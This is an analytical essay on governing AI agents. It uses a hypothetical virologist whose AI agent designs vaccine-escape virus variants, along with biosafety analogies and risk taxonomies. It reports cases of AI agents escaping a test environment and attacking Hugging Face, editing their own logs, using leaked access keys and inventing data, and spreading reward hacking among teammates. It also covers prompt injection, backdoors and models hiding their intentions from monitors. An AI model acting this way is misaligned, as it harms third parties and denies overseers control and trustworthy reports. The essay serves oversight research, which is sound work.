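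By one in the morning, the AI agent has found that the vaccine works against all 40 strains. Its task is to find weak points, so it designs new variants likely to escape the vaccine and has the robots start making them. The first cultures are growing when the virologist arrives at nine.

The project has probably become banned research, although no person intended that. The AI agent hasn't yet produced a vaccine-resistant virus, but there is a substantial risk that it will, which is enough under the policy. The duty to stop therefore arose soon after one o'clock, when everybody was asleep. It is unclear whether the 24-hour reporting period starts then or when the virologist finds out.

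| Who might have noticed | What they could see | When |
|---|---|---|
| The virologist | The full record, if they read it | From nine in the morning |
| The university committee | Nothing, because the virologist had reported no risk | After a report |
| NIH and the national review body | The virologist's written statement, which the review body might audit | Probably months later, if at all |
| A DNA supplier | A sequence and the university's name | During an order, if there was one |
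| The software that controls the robots | Every instruction | Before each step |

The virologist should have noticed at nine, and has until at least one the next morning to report it. If they read only the AI agent's summary, which mentions 40 successful tests and some follow-up work, the cultures might grow for a week. The penalty for failing to recognise the research would then be harsh but fair, because the virologist had let the agent change its own plan with a live virus and had given it a goal that made this change likely. Nobody on the list could have stopped the work at one o'clock. The control software could have, but nobody had set it up to check.

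### How to stop it before breakfast

The simplest remedy is to put fixed bounds on the protocol. In the Ginkgo project, GPT-5 could choose only from listed ingredients within set volumes, and it couldn't write the robots' protocols. Similar bounds could limit the virologist's robots to the approved test on the 40 strains. But bounds work only if the people who write them anticipate every loophole. GPT-5 got around a rule that fixed the volume of one ingredient, and the team closed the gap only after the robots had run the plate. Bounds also control an experiment's steps, not its results, so an experiment that goes to plan can still produce something dangerous, as happened with the lethal mousepox virus.

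Fixed bounds would also block useful ideas. An alternative is to make the AI agent wait for a person's approval whenever a new plan approaches one of the seven outcomes. Similarly, at Ginkgo, GPT-5 could ask for new ingredients but couldn't use them until people had bought them. In the vaccine project, waiting would have delayed the work by eight hours.

It is hard to recognise when a boundary is near, since the test is what experts would expect to happen. The AI agent shouldn't make that judgement alone. When Anthropic studied its own incident, fresh copies of Mythos 5 recognised signs of a real system far more often than the model had while pursuing its task. A separate AI system that checks each plan, and isn't tasked with finishing the experiment, might likewise be more reliable. But if it raised too many false alarms, the virologist might start approving plans without reading them.

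Logs would show which cultures to destroy and help the virologist to report on time, though they wouldn't have stopped anything at one o'clock. Google's system keeps video and a record of the robots' actions. Such records are better evidence than the AI agent's own account. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026) warns that an AI agent can follow a correct protocol, get a real measurement and still attach an invented explanation, which nothing in the physical experiment will expose. The university would also have to store the logs where the AI agent can't change them, because Mythos 5 edited its earlier activity in the British tests.

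If the robots belong to a cloud laboratory, the government could require the laboratory to obtain the approved plan and reject any run that goes beyond it. Officials could copy parts of the DNA policy, including verified screening and long-term records. Unlike the other remedies, this requirement would work against a customer who wanted to make a weapon. It could also cover companies without federal grants, which the 2026 policy only encourages to follow its procedures. But a laboratory that runs one part of an experiment might not recognise the danger if the AI agent sends the other parts elsewhere.

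For the virologist, the best combination is a narrow set of permitted steps and human approval for anything outside it. Logs are a necessary backup. Placing a duty on the facility matters most when the investigator doesn't control the robots.

### Students and machines

Heads of laboratories are already accountable for things they don't do themselves, such as a doctoral student's unapproved experiment or an incubator that overheats. The 2026 policy requires investigators to train and oversee the people in their laboratories, and few universities would excuse a professor because the bad idea was a student's. By the same reasoning, the virologist is accountable for what the AI agent does.

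This is a good reply to anyone who thinks nobody would be responsible, but it helps less with prevention, because the usual ways of supervising students and machines don't carry over well to AI agents. A student has had the annual training that the policy requires, has a career to lose, and may mention an idea to a colleague before trying it. Students also work slowly enough that a weekly meeting can catch a change of direction. An incubator needs less supervision because it does only what it is set to do. An AI agent can change direction as a student can, but it works much faster and through the night, so it may have run hundreds of experiments by the next weekly meeting.

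The reply also depends on the supervisor having some control. An investigator who rents the AI agent from one company and the robots from another may be unable to set bounds or see the original logs. In the statement to NIH, the investigator would then be promising continuous evaluation without any means of carrying it out. Such an investigator should get those controls written into the contracts before signing, or keep the AI agent away from live pathogens.

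## Can AI governance copy the division between biosafety and biosecurity?

The virologist whose AI agent grew new virus variants overnight already works under two sets of rules. Biosafety rules protect people from accidental exposure or release, and biosecurity rules protect the laboratory's contents from theft, diversion and deliberate release. Several writers have proposed dividing AI risk in the same way, so that AI safety covers unintended harm and AI security covers attackers. But the virologist's cultures are hard to place in either category, because nobody stole them or meant any harm, and nothing leaked or spilled.

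### Two fields, sometimes one word

The World Health Organization's *Laboratory biosafety manual, fourth edition* (2020) defines biosafety as the principles, technologies and practices that prevent "unintentional exposure to biological agents or their inadvertent release". (Biological agents are microbes, toxins and other infectious material.) The manual describes biosecurity as measures against loss, theft, misuse, diversion and intentional release. A training course called *Biorisk Management* describes biosafety as protecting people from pathogens and biosecurity as protecting pathogens from people.

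The division has since become less clear. WHO's *Laboratory biosecurity guidance* (2024) extends biosecurity to accidental loss and accidental unauthorised access, so it now covers a visitor who enters a restricted room by mistake. WHO still defines a threat as a "malicious intention and ability" to cause harm, but it describes biosafety and biosecurity as a continuum.

Many languages use one word for both safety and security, such as German *Sicherheit* and Spanish *seguridad*, so specialists have had to find a second word. The University of Barcelona's *WHO Laboratory Biosecurity Guidance*, a machine-translated web page, uses "biocustody", apparently for biosecurity. French has two words, but which one means safety depends on the field. Biosafety is *sécurité biologique*, while nuclear safety is *sûreté nucléaire*. Even in English, people in some countries say "biosecurity" when they mean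 biosafety, according to the University of North Carolina's *Biological Safety Manual*.

### Shared measures and conflicting ones

Some measures belong mainly to one field. Gloves and ventilated cabinets keep microbes away from staff, while background checks are meant to keep out thieves. But a lot of the equipment and paperwork serves both fields. WHO's *Biorisk management* (2006) gives the example of a standby generator, which keeps both the ventilation and the security systems running in a power cut. Self-closing doors also help with both. Safety staff can use an inventory to see what hazards they have, and security staff can use it to notice a missing vial. GovAI's *A Biosafety Agenda for AI-Bio Governance* adds that safety training and reports of near misses can expose work outside the required protocols, whatever the motive.

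The best-known conflict between biosafety and biosecurity is over the sign on the laboratory door. Laboratories used to name the pathogens inside so that cleaners and firefighters knew the hazard, but a thief could use the same sign to find them. WHO now recommends that the sign give only the safety level and people to contact. Virginia Tech keeps its list of biological agents inside the room, preferably on the back of the door. Locks cause a similar problem because they may delay a rescue crew as well as a thief. If no law requires a biosecurity programme, UNC puts the health of staff and the surrounding area first.

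Deciding what to publish is harder. Other laboratories can learn from a detailed accident report, but WHO notes that security rules may prohibit publishing one. AI developers have the same problem. A full account of how AI agents got out of a test environment helps other companies prevent similar escapes, but it also helps anyone who wants to copy the method.

### Three releases with uncertain causes

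Sorting incidents by intent requires knowing what happened, which can take years to establish.

In April 1979, anthrax killed at least 66 people in the Soviet city of Sverdlovsk (now Yekaterinburg). Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. President Boris Yeltsin acknowledged a military cause in 1992, and in 1994 Matthew Meselson and colleagues reported in *Science* that most of the victims had lived or worked in a narrow zone downwind of a military biological facility. Few experts now doubt that the anthrax escaped from there, though the amount released and exactly what went wrong remain uncertain. The release was an accident, but it came from a secret weapons programme that the Biological Weapons Convention prohibited, so better biosafety might have saved the victims while also helping that programme run smoothly.

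The second case is still unsolved. In 1977 an H1N1 influenza strain that had been absent for about two decades reappeared in China and the Soviet Union and spread around the world. It was nearly identical to strains from around 1950, which would be very unusual if it had been circulating and mutating since then. Michelle Rozo and Gigi Gronvall reviewed the evidence in 2015 and considered a laboratory accident, a vaccine trial that went wrong and a deliberate release. They concluded that the origin wasn't natural but that more evidence was needed to determine what had happened. If it was a vaccine trial, scientists deliberately gave people the virus without intending to start an epidemic.

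The anthrax letters of 2001 were clearly a deliberate attack, but who sent them is disputed. They killed five people in the United States and infected 17 others. American officials spent years investigating a scientist they later cleared. In 2010 they concluded that Bruce Ivins, an anthrax researcher at an army biodefence laboratory, had sent the letters and acted alone. Ivins had died in 2008, so no court tested the case against him. In 2011 a National Research Council committee found that the scientific evidence alone couldn't establish where the anthrax came from. WHO thinks that better biosecurity might not have stopped the letters, but that good laboratory records might have helped to clear innocent suspects.

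If the official account is right, the sender was authorized to be in the laboratory, so tighter security at the entrance would have made no difference.

In all three cases, outsiders depended heavily on records that someone else held, as Hugging Face did in July 2026. Doctors treat anthrax the same way whether a filter failure or a terrorist caused the release, and a company under attack has to shut out the intruder whether or not a person intended the attack. The cause matters more for the later investigation and for deciding who pays.

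### What the AI version gains

Lin, Sun and Shroff (2025), in *AI Safety vs. AI Security*, divide the two fields by intent. They explain the difference with a message sent over a noisy line. The sender can attach a checksum, a short number calculated from the message, and the receiver recalculates it to check whether noise has changed the message. An attacker can alter the message and attach a new checksum to match, so the sender needs a code that depends on a secret key to protect against tampering.

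Qi, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *AI Risk Management Should Incorporate Both Safety and Security*, distinguish the two fields by what each protects. Safety work prevents a system from harming its surroundings, and security work protects the system from malicious outsiders. This is close to the training course's version, with a model in place of the pathogen. Dividing the fields by intent can give a different answer. For example, a criminal who uses a model to write a scam intends harm but doesn't tamper with the model.

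American institutions have often kept the fields apart. Qi and colleagues point out that a National Science Foundation programme on safe machine learning excluded research on defending systems against adversaries, while the Pentagon's research agency funded that work separately. The *International AI Safety Report*, however, counts malicious use as a safety matter.

The main benefit of a division is that each field can use methods that suit its problems. Safety engineers can often estimate the chance of a failure from past data. That works badly against attackers, because a fault that occurs by accident one time in a million may occur every time if somebody knows how to trigger it. Security engineers therefore prefer to plan for the worst case. WHO similarly lets laboratory biosecurity assessors disregard likelihood and look mainly at consequences. Drills also differ, because staff who have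 practised cleaning up a spill won't necessarily know what to do about a missing vial.

People have also applied ideas from biosafety to more than accidental harm. *Reducing malicious use of synthetic media research* (2019) drew on laboratory safety officers, training and graded safety levels for ideas on limiting deliberate harm from machine learning. A forum post, *Biosafety regulations BMBL and their relevance for AI*, proposed the American laboratory guidelines as a model for AI rules in general.

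Others think biology is a poor guide. *Biorisk is an Unhelpful Analogy for AI Risk* argues that pathogens attack bodies, which change slowly and have evolved defences, whereas AI systems could do harm through computers, infrastructure, politics and much else. A commenter replied that an analogy's value depends on the point someone is using it to make. That seems right, since the range of ways AI could do harm matters little to whether intent is a sensible way to divide the work, but matters a lot to anyone hoping to copy a laboratory's containment.

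### When the contained thing looks for the way out

A pathogen can escape through a gap without looking for one, whereas a thief looks for gaps and makes plans. But a thief is a person, so guards can question them and courts can punish them. UNC's method for assessing biosecurity risks keeps the pathogen and the thief separate by building each scenario from an item, an adversary and an action, such as a vial, a resentful technician and a theft. When OpenAI's AI agents got out of their test environment and attacked Hugging Face, the agents were both the item and the adversary.

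WHO's definitions fit AI awkwardly. WHO defines the likelihood of a biosecurity incident as the possibility that a "defined actor" will choose a tactic and successfully exploit a vulnerability. The AI agents did both, but WHO's definition of a threat requires malice, and most of the agents seem to have been looking for information about how the test was scored. The attack was obviously a security incident for Hugging Face, but Lin and colleagues would presumably call it a safety failure, since they put misaligned objectives under safety and list only human adversaries.

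Infected laboratory animals are a better biosafety precedent than the virus. A monkey may test the latch on its cage every day, although it has no malice and nobody has told it to. Its keepers fit a latch it can't open and don't spend much time on its motives. Biosafety therefore already deals with unintended harm from something that actively tests its containment. But a monkey can't use passwords that somebody left online, as OpenAI's agents did, or leave instructions for many others.

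An AI agent therefore calls for both kinds of planning. Testers can measure how often it oversteps, as they would with accidents, but that rate doesn't predict which gap it will find. An agent searching for a way through may find overnight a flaw that no user would stumble on in years, so engineers should assume that it will find the flaw, as they would with a burglar.

UNC warns that resources are finite and that a laboratory shouldn't try to protect against every conceivable risk. AI governance should likewise save worst-case planning for agents that could do serious damage, rather than extend it to calendar assistants. The absence of a human attacker isn't a good reason to skip that planning for the more dangerous agents.

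Dividing the work by intent could also lead staff to respond too weakly. OpenAI's on-call staff saw no need to stop the test run behind the June alarm. They would very likely have reacted differently if they had traced the alarm to a foreign hacker. The public record doesn't show that they were separating safety from security, but anyone who expects danger to come from outside would naturally worry less about their own test.

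AI governance can copy the separate bodies of expertise in biosafety and biosecurity, but it shouldn't use intent to decide which of them handles an incident. Biologists have had trouble with that rule even though pathogens, unlike AI systems, can't plan.

### The nuclear industry's third category

Nuclear regulators divide their work into safety, security and safeguards. Safety and security developed through separate negotiations and treaties, though Qi and colleagues note that the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) has recently encouraged the two communities to cooperate more. Under safeguards, IAEA inspectors check that governments aren't secretly diverting nuclear material to weapons.

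| Nuclear field | What might cause the harm | Nearest AI equivalent |
|---|---|---|
| Safety | Equipment failure, human error or a natural disaster | A model that malfunctions |
| Security | Thieves, saboteurs or disloyal staff | Someone who steals or hijacks a model |
| Safeguards | The state that controls the material | A developer that conceals what its models are doing |

The table doesn't cover an AI agent that looks for a way to escape, because nuclear material doesn't act on its own. But nuclear safeguards include an idea mostly missing from biosafety and biosecurity, that the party in charge may itself need checking. Inspectors compare a state's accounts with their own measurements, and any discrepancy needs an explanation even before anyone knows whether it came from theft, diversion or an arithmetic error.

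AI needs similar checks, both on what companies report about their AI agents and on what the agents report about their own work. The comparison is weaker on measurement, because inspectors can weigh plutonium and check it against the records, but there is no agreed quantity of AI behaviour to check in this way.

### The AI agent as an insider

Both biosecurity and nuclear security plan for insiders, people with a legitimate reason to be in the building. In October 2026 Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, argued that companies should treat advanced models like any powerful insider who might err or be compromised. The Next Web's *Satya Nadella says companies should treat AI models as insider risks* (2026) reports that he also wanted an authorised person to be able to stop a model mid-task.

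The insider is a better model for AI agents than either the pathogen or the thief. An insider needs some access to be useful, so the employer limits that access and monitors its use without first having to prove bad intentions. Nadella's wording doesn't require malice either, but it leaves out part of the problem. No outsider had compromised OpenAI's agents, and "err" understates their attack on a company they had noted was out of bounds.

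Some of the usual ways of managing human insiders apply to AI agents better than others. WHO's suggested checks on laboratory staff include criminal records, finances, drug use and social network activity, none of which an AI agent has. Developers can put the same model through the same situation hundreds of times, as Anthropic did when it reran the Mythos 5 incident, which no employer can do with a job candidate. But mistakenly approving a model may put the same fault into every copy, unlike a mistake in hiring a technician, which puts one unreliable person in the laboratory.

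WHO also relies on colleagues to report worrying behaviour, and the accused get a chance to answer. The outside reviewers of the Hugging Face attack found no AI agent that had alerted a human. A company that treats its AI agents as insiders can't count on them to report one another, so it needs people or separate systems to monitor them.

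## Does the division of AI risk into misuse and accident survive AI agents?

Many lists of AI risks divide harm into misuse and accident, much as laboratories separate biosecurity from biosafety. Under this division, a break-in that someone ordered and one that an AI agent chose by itself belong in different categories, even if the victim's logs look the same.

### From two categories to three

A 2018 report on the malicious use of AI, by Miles Brundage and colleagues, gave a definition that covers anyone who deploys an AI system, or compromises somebody else's, with the aim of undermining another party's security. Shah, Irpan and colleagues quote it in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025). (AGI is artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that can match skilled people at most mental work.) The definition depends on the person's aim, and harm without such an aim was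 usually called an "accident".

Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019), in *Thinking About Risks From AI*, thought the division was useful but left out a great deal. They argued that both categories draw attention to the last step before the harm, either the person who misused the system or the system that misbehaved. Their example is the Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in 2018. Commentators first blamed its vision system, but investigators found that the car had detected the victim early enough to stop. Engineers had switched off the emergency brake because they feared an oversensitive one would make the car look worse than its competitors. They also felt pressure to impress a new chief executive, who was reportedly considering cutting the self-driving unit.

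Zwetsloot and Dafoe called for a "structural" perspective on such cases. It applies when the danger would stay about the same even if one person behaved differently. After an avalanche, they suggest, it may be more useful to ask why the slope was so steep than who set it off.

Later writers often treated structural risk as a third category. The forum post *Clarifications about structural risk from AI* argues that it is better understood as a way of looking at any risk. The Uber crash had structural causes, but the engineers also made a bad decision. Pressure to publish research can likewise spread a model that someone then misuses. On this view, it makes little sense to ask what share of AI risk is structural.

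### Does "accident" excuse carelessness?

Krueger (2023), in *Why I hate the "accident vs. misuse" AI x-risk dichotomy*, criticizes the division more harshly. ("X-risk" is short for existential risk, such as human extinction.) Krueger expects the typical disaster to come from developers who could see a danger and accepted it for their own benefit. Krueger argues that calling this an "accident" lets the developers off by suggesting that nobody could have known, when "a known side-effect is not an accident." The word "misuse" is also wrong because it suggests that someone set out to do harm, and almost nobody wants to destroy the world.

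Several people replied that the word doesn't have this meaning. Steven Byrnes pointed out that President Carter's commission on the Three Mile Island nuclear accident assigned plenty of blame. Rohin Shah, later the lead author of the Google DeepMind paper on AGI safety, noted that people call the Boeing 737 MAX crashes accidents and still blame Boeing. He thought "structural", rather than "accident", made it sound as if no particular person or company had done wrong. Krueger conceded that this was a good point, but worried that blaming developers would make people think more careful developers were the whole solution, when competition also pushes developers to take risks.

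Rob Bensinger opposed a commenter's suggestion to replace "accident" with "recklessness" or "gross negligence". He argued that engineers who hear about "recklessness risk" may decide the danger is low because they don't feel reckless, and that the term shifts attention from the AI system to its developers' psychology. He also disliked "accident" because it sounds minor, like breaking a plate.

Krueger's critics are right about ordinary usage, but Krueger is right that the category of "accident" hides differences that matter. The farmer who cut a firebreak and the farmer who never thought about the wind both burned down the barn by accident. The category also groups OpenAI's decision to resume its tests after AI agents had taken over a server with an unforeseeable hardware fault. Bensinger's worry about self-examination applies mainly to recklessness, since an engineer with a clear conscience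 can still be negligent.

### Newer ways of sorting the risks

Shah and colleagues' scheme sorts risks by which actor, if any, has bad intent. Misuse occurs when a user deliberately gets an AI system to cause harm against the developer's wishes. Misalignment occurs when the AI system knowingly causes harm that the developer didn't want. A mistake occurs when the system causes harm without knowing it will. Structural risks arise from interactions among many people, organisations or AI systems, where changing any one of them would not prevent the harm.

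"Knowingly" has a broad technical meaning here. A system counts as causing harm knowingly if the reason for the harm is present in the system or its training, even if it can't put that reason into words. If a chatbot jokes about death to somebody at a funeral, but nobody told it about the funeral, the joke is a mistake because the reason for the harm lies outside the system.

This definition helps answer whether Mythos 5 knew it was attacking real systems. Fresh copies of the model recognised most of the signs that the systems were real, so Mythos 5 probably had the information it needed to tell. That points to misalignment, whatever its chain of thought contained.

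Shah and colleagues say that their four areas of risk overlap and don't cover every risk. A misaligned AI system might, for example, recruit a criminal to help it steal its own weights. They grouped the risks this way because each group needs different remedies.

*The AI risk repository* (2024), a database from MIT, uses three separate codes. Entity records whether a human, an AI system or something else caused the harm. Timing records whether it happened before or after deployment. Intent records whether the harm was an expected outcome of pursuing a goal. Under these codes, an AI system can cause intentional harm that no human intended, a combination that neither "misuse" nor "accident" describes well. The definition of intent doesn't specify whose expectation counts. In the bus-journey example, the AI agent planned the break-in, but the analyst didn't expect it.

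A later scheme, *Astra* (2026), uses similar factors but loses some of this advantage. It attributes design failures to the AI system and intentional human acts to the user, so an AI agent that deliberately chooses a harmful means has no obvious place in it.

*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) has the most official scheme, which is also the closest to the old division into misuse and accident. Its three categories, as Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards* explains them, are malicious use; malfunctions, in which a system fails or operates outside its intended parameters; and systemic risks to society. Loss of control counts as a malfunction, according to IISD's *Expert Report Identifies AI Risks, Recommends Solutions*. An AI agent that breaks out of a test environment therefore falls into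 the same category as a chatbot that gives misleading information.

### The case for dropping the distinction

Ngo (2024), in *Reframing AGI Threat Models*, a talk based on research at OpenAI, proposed that people stop separating misuse from misalignment altogether. The argument has four premises:

1. When AI systems become agents, the way to misuse one is to give it a goal and let it work by itself.
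2. After that, its conduct looks much the same as that of an AI agent that chose the harmful goal without being told to. Only the very beginning differs.
3. Defenders therefore need many of the same tools in both cases.
4. What the right policy is depends heavily on who is involved and how powerful they are, which neither label reveals.

Ngo would instead look for "misaligned coalitions", groups of humans and AI systems that try to grab power illegitimately. They range from terrorist groups to law-breaking companies. Ngo says defenders usually don't need to know whether the humans or the AI systems are in charge.

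The 2025 espionage campaign is good evidence for the first premise, since its operators picked the targets and left most of the work to Claude Code. The Hugging Face attack supports the second, because the victim couldn't tell from its logs that the attacker was taking a test.

To illustrate the overlap in defences, Ngo compares detecting a backdoor, a hidden trigger that an attacker has put into a model, with detecting a model that behaves well until it starts misbehaving of its own accord. In both cases, some rare input makes the model behave completely differently. Similarly, a jailbreak usually comes from a human, but a message from another AI system could have the same effect.

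The risk of biological weapons could justify either restricting or releasing powerful AI models, depending on who might use the weapons. Keeping the models off the open internet looks sensible if the main worry is terrorists, but if it is a government, which will have such models anyway, releasing them may be better because everyone else could then build defences.

These are good reasons not to build two entirely separate systems of defence. But misaligned coalitions are a poor replacement for the old categories, because most undirected harm, including the attack on Hugging Face, involves no attempt to grab power. Ngo was thinking of much larger dangers, but even for those, the "very beginning" matters if somebody could have acted then, for instance by closing a criminal's account.

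### Who has to be stopped

The best defence of the distinction is that preventing misuse and preventing accidents require stopping different people and systems. To prevent misuse, Shah and colleagues would train models to refuse harmful requests, restrict dangerous capabilities to vetted users and protect the weights from theft. To prevent misalignment, they would improve the feedback a model gets in training and, in case the training fails, limit the damage by treating the model as an untrusted insider. Vetting the bus-journey analyst would achieve nothing because the analyst intended no harm, and improving a model's training would not change a criminal's intentions.

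Monitoring and access controls help against both dangers, as Ngo's argument implies, but developers have to take different precautions for each. Shah and colleagues warn that training a model on the monitor's verdicts may teach it to hide its bad behaviour. *Deviant Machines* (Lemieux and Abouzeid, 2026) describes experiments in which this happened. When researchers penalised a model for writing down bad intentions, it stopped writing them down but continued to misbehave.

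Reducing one risk can also increase the other. *Misalignment or misuse?* (Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2025) considers a future AGI that outperforms humans at every kind of intellectual work. If it is misaligned, it may try to take power from people, since power is useful for almost any goal. If it is aligned, in the narrow sense that it tries to do what its designers or users want, it will serve whoever controls it, including a would-be dictator. People can rely on an AI system to carry out a plan only if it is aligned to some degree, so progress on alignment could make deliberate misuse easier.

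They describe this as a tradeoff that depends on circumstances, and accept that some ways of aligning AI might avoid it. But they argue that many current techniques plausibly increase the risk of catastrophic misuse. They focus on AGI and say only that present systems might have a milder form of the same tradeoff.

In the milder form of the tradeoff, training an AI agent to follow instructions more faithfully might keep the analyst's agent out of the university's server, but it would also make the agent more dependable for a burglar. Training it to refuse unauthorised break-ins, whoever asks, would help in both cases, so the tradeoff isn't universal. But a developer that measured only the total risk might not notice that a change had reduced one danger and increased the other. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity* similarly warns against combining misalignment, misuse, organisational failure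 and competition into one risk equation just because they interact.

### Cheating that spreads

Tests of misalignment usually examine one AI agent at a time, but in a team, an agent's behaviour may depend on what the others have done. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, studied this in 17 preregistered experiments with 20,111 AI agents running on six commercial models. Reward hacking means getting a passing score by exploiting a flaw in the grading.

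Each AI agent received a programming problem in which one of the tests was wrong, so any correct program would fail it. The instructions banned tampering with the tests or writing code that recognised particular test inputs. They told the agent to stop and explain if it couldn't complete the task as specified. The agent could honestly fail the test or report the fault, or it could cheat by writing code that gave the wrong answer the test required.

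Some of the AI agents could also open a shared record of their teammates' code. In most of these experiments, code was automatically labeled as accepted if it passed the tests and as rejected if it didn't. The results below come from several experiments, all using OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna.

| What the AI agent saw | Share that cheated |
|---|---|
| The problem alone | 7% |
| An empty team record, and a notice that code passing the tests is accepted | 33% |
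| A record containing only honest work | 4% |
| A teammate's cheat, accepted | 94% |
| A cheat marked as accepted, then a line stating that an audit had reversed this | 68% |
| A cheat that an AI reviewer had nearly always rejected | 34% |
| An accepted cheat, and a warning in the team chat from an honest agent | 82% |
| An unlabelled cheat, and the same warning | 20% |

Vaid offers two explanations. Agents may treat the label as permission, or they may learn a method that works from the record. There is evidence for both. The notice about acceptance led 30 of 68 lone agents to cheat when they had no example to copy, which suggests permission. But in another experiment, most agents copied a cheat that the record marked as rejected, so they were also picking up the method.

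The cheating carried over to new problems in the same conversation. Among AI agents that had seen an accepted cheat, 70% cheated on a second problem whose record was empty, compared with 32% of agents whose first record had also been empty. The difference largely disappeared when a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes.

Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 AI agents, each with one planted cheater. Every agent could see the unlabelled code of six neighbours. On the first problem, the share of agents that cheated rose from 11% to 30% over three further rounds. Of the agents with a cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. Warnings from planted honest agents kept the final share of cheaters to 12%. Cheating didn't spread on a second problem, where all 3,055 agents followed the rule.

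The model also matters a great deal. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat. This result may not hold in other settings, since Vaid cites a study in which an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.7, copied cheats far more often than GPT-5.5.

Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments and used only programming problems. A case at Google DeepMind is less artificial. The Next Web's *100 DeepMind agents were told not to cheat. 14% did anyway* reports that researchers gave 100 AI agents mathematical conjectures to prove. One agent found a flaw in the grader, and a way to exploit it spread through a shared library in 27 minutes. About a quarter of the agents responded by auditing the work, boycotting it or filing complaints.

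It is less certain how much contagion contributed to the attack on Hugging Face. Lemieux and Abouzeid mention an OpenAI agent that had hesitated but went ahead after another posted "GO authorization arrived!" on their message board. But Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* points out that an agent was unlikely to find the board unless it was already looking for ways to cheat, so the agents that joined in may have been unusually willing. Vaid's experiments don't have this problem, because Vaid decided what each agent could see.

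The study also complicates Shah and colleagues' account of misalignment. They treat misalignment as a property of the model, so a tester can assess it for particular inputs by examining the model alone. A tester who gave GPT-5.6 Luna these problems without a team would have found it cheating 7% of the time. The rate rose to 94%, with the same weights and rule, once an accepted cheat was in view. Testers therefore also need to examine the team and its records.

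### A third word

Lemieux and Abouzeid, two researchers at Georgetown University, borrow a term from criminology and call the AI agents' conduct *deviance*, meaning a departure from a rule that a particular audience holds. The audience might be the user, the developer or an outsider whose computer the agent touched. Lemieux and Abouzeid argue that "crime" implies an intent that AI systems don't have. "Misalignment" directs attention to the developer, although software registries, website hosts and victims also missed chances to stop the 2026 incidents.

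Their account is most useful for separating who acted from why. For each of 18 incidents, they answered both questions and rated their confidence in each answer separately. They have high confidence that AI agents carried out the Hugging Face attack, but only medium confidence in the reason, which the investigators dispute. Anthropic revised its diagnosis in September but did not change its answer about who had acted.

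In another case, someone asked an internal OpenAI model for data on county earnings. When the model couldn't get the data normally, it searched GitHub for leaked access keys and logged in with one. When that failed too, it gave nine values and claimed to have copied them from a chart. The record of what the model did is clear, but Lemieux and Abouzeid have low confidence in any explanation of why it did it.

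They then assign duties to prevent harm according to what each party controls, without deciding who is to blame. The developer can restrain the AI agent, the victim can protect the target, and whoever runs the setting can close its loopholes. Mythos 5 was able to publish its malicious package partly because the public repository hadn't blocked one provider of disposable email addresses. Blocking it would have been an easy precaution, but that doesn't put the repository at fault for the attack.

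"Deviance" is a very broad term. It also covers a research experiment in which one Claude agent declined to invent new misalignment techniques, and others did the same after reading its notes. Lemieux and Abouzeid accept that some people would welcome that refusal. They would judge an act of deviance by whether somebody had authorised it, whether the people entitled to object could see and overrule it, and whether it was logged. Their sample contains only incidents that somebody noticed and disclosed, so it can't show how common deviance is. It also excludes attacks that humans directed, so "deviance" can't replace "misuse".

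### Six cases

The schemes agree on simple cases and differ on several that matter for AI agents. The table's second column follows the older division. The *International AI Safety Report* would classify the cases the same way, but under the names "malicious use" and "malfunction". The remaining columns apply Google DeepMind's four areas, MIT's codes for entity and intent, Ngo's coalitions, and deviance as Lemieux and Abouzeid study it.

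| Case | Misuse or accident? | Area of risk | Entity and intent | Misaligned coalition? | Deviance? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Directed attack: a criminal orders an AI agent to break into a hospital's network | Misuse | Misuse | Human, intentional | Only if the aim is power | No, a human directed it |
| Vague order, reckless means: the bus-journey analyst's AI agent breaks into a university | Accident | Misalignment | AI, intentional | No | Yes |
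| Hijacked AI agent: a hidden instruction on a web page makes it send out private data | Misuse by the attacker | Misuse, if the attacker counts as a user | Human, intentional | Only if the aim is power | No, a human directed it |
| Planted backdoor: a saboteur tampers with a model's training so that a secret phrase makes it cause harm | Misuse by the saboteur | Misuse and misalignment | Human, intentional | Only if the aim is power | No, a human directed it |
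| Negligent release: a company sells an AI agent that often overstepped in tests, and it breaks into a stranger's server | Accident | Misalignment, perhaps with structural causes | Human, unintentional, or AI, intentional | No | Yes |
| Cheating that spreads among AI agents | Accident | Misalignment, perhaps with structural causes | AI, intentional | No | Yes |

The backdoor belongs in two of Google DeepMind's areas because the saboteur has given the model a flaw that its designers would never endorse. Both classifications are useful, since someone has to catch the saboteur and someone has to repair the model. A definition of misuse that refers to the user fits the hijacked AI agent poorly, because the user is the victim. The 2018 definition fits better because it includes compromising someone else's system.

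None of the schemes deals well with negligent release. MIT's codes can at least record that a human decision caused the harm, but "unintentional" would apply equally to a careless company and a careful one. Most of the other labels describe what the AI agent did and omit the decision to sell it, which is what Krueger complained about.

### Where the division still helps

The division does little to explain motive. If an attack was misuse, investigators know that some person had an aim, and identifying it may help them predict the next target. Classifying the attack as an accident only rules out such a person. The distinction between misalignment and mistakes is more informative, but it takes time to apply. Anthropic changed its assessment after about six weeks and many reruns.

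Misuse and accident are too few categories for assigning blame. A comment under *Clarifications about structural risk from AI* recommends the law's finer grades of fault instead. These can distinguish a company that ignored warnings from one that was unlucky. They also work better when several people are involved. The person who planted the hidden web instruction intended harm, while the operator who let an AI agent read untrusted pages while it had access to private files may have been negligent.

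How to classify a case that involves both misuse and accident depends on the purpose of the classification. If someone tries to become a dictator but loses control of the AI system, Bensinger counts the result as an accident, because the person's wishes made no difference to the outcome. That makes sense for an engineer who has to fix the system, but a prosecutor would still care what the person had been trying to do.

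The division is most useful for choosing defences, as long as misalignment is treated as a separate category and not counted as accident. A developer with a limited budget has to decide how much to spend on vetting customers and how much on retraining the model, and it can't do this sensibly without estimating the dangers of misuse and misalignment separately. It can then use the same monitoring and access controls against both, as Ngo recommends, and test its AI agents in teams as well as alone.

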